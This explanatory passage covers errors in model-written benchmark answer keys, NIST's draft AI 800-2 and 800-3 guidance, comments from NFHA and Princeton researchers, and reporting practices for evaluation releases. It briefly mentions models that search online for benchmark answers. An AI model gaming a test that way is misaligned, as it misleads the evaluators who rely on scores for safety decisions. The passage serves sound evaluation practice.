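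**Safety decisions.** Errors in an answer key can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model scores above 95% on a test of hazardous knowledge, but 6% of the answers in the key are wrong. A model that knows every correct answer would score 94% and not trigger the safeguards. For decisions like this, experts should check every question, and at least two should answer it before seeing the key.

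In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, and 17 other organisations asked for stricter standards in other high-stakes fields, including housing, lending, employment and healthcare. In an earlier NFHA test of whether models steer home buyers by race, people who checked the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed.

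NCIEA (2026), a US organisation that works on educational testing, accepts that AI can write test questions but wants human experts to remain mainly responsible for defining and validating what a test measures.

### What official guidance asks

NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The practices, which NIST describes as voluntary and preliminary, cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST mainly asks evaluators to document what a benchmark measures and how they will use the results, guard against models that search for the answers online, report uncertainty, and avoid claims that go beyond the test.

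In the draft, NIST also asks evaluators to look for bugs and to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers ask NIST to add a warning about faulty answer keys. Like Zhai and colleagues, they found that wrong keys make models look overconfident. When they used only verified tasks from a customer-service benchmark, almost every model predicted its own success more accurately.

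The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the United States and nine other members, published guidance in July 2026 that complements the NIST draft. The network asks evaluators to inspect questions by hand where possible, start with small trial runs, keep complete records of the models' replies and the grader's decisions, and read the replies to failed questions. But the guidance is for people who use existing evaluations and explicitly leaves out how to build one, so it gives no figure for how many answers in a model-written key people should check.

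Statistical guidance leaves a similar gap. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, explains how to estimate the uncertainty of benchmark scores, with examples from 22 models and three benchmarks. Ordinary confidence intervals account for the choice of questions and for variation between a model's replies, but they are calculated as if the answer key were correct. A score can therefore be wrong by several points even when its interval is narrow.

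### What a release should report

Readers need enough detail to estimate the remaining errors themselves. A model-written test should come with:

- the models that wrote, screened and revised the questions, with their exact versions
- the source passage for each answer, and the date of the source
- the rule for deciding whether a question was disputed, and the number in each group
- the number of questions that people checked in each group, how they chose them, and whether the checkers saw the key first
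- the checkers' qualifications, and how often they disagreed
- the errors found in each group, and an estimate for the unchecked questions with its margin of error (in the audit above, about 11 errors and plausibly up to 31)
- the number of questions removed because models found them too easy or too hard
- the grader's version and instructions, and how often it agreed with people
- results for individual questions, unless the test is secret
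- the version number, a list of corrections, and the questions still in doubt

The grader's version matters because a provider can withdraw a model. NFHA warns that a withdrawal can break an evaluation that depends on the model, and recommends planning for a replacement.
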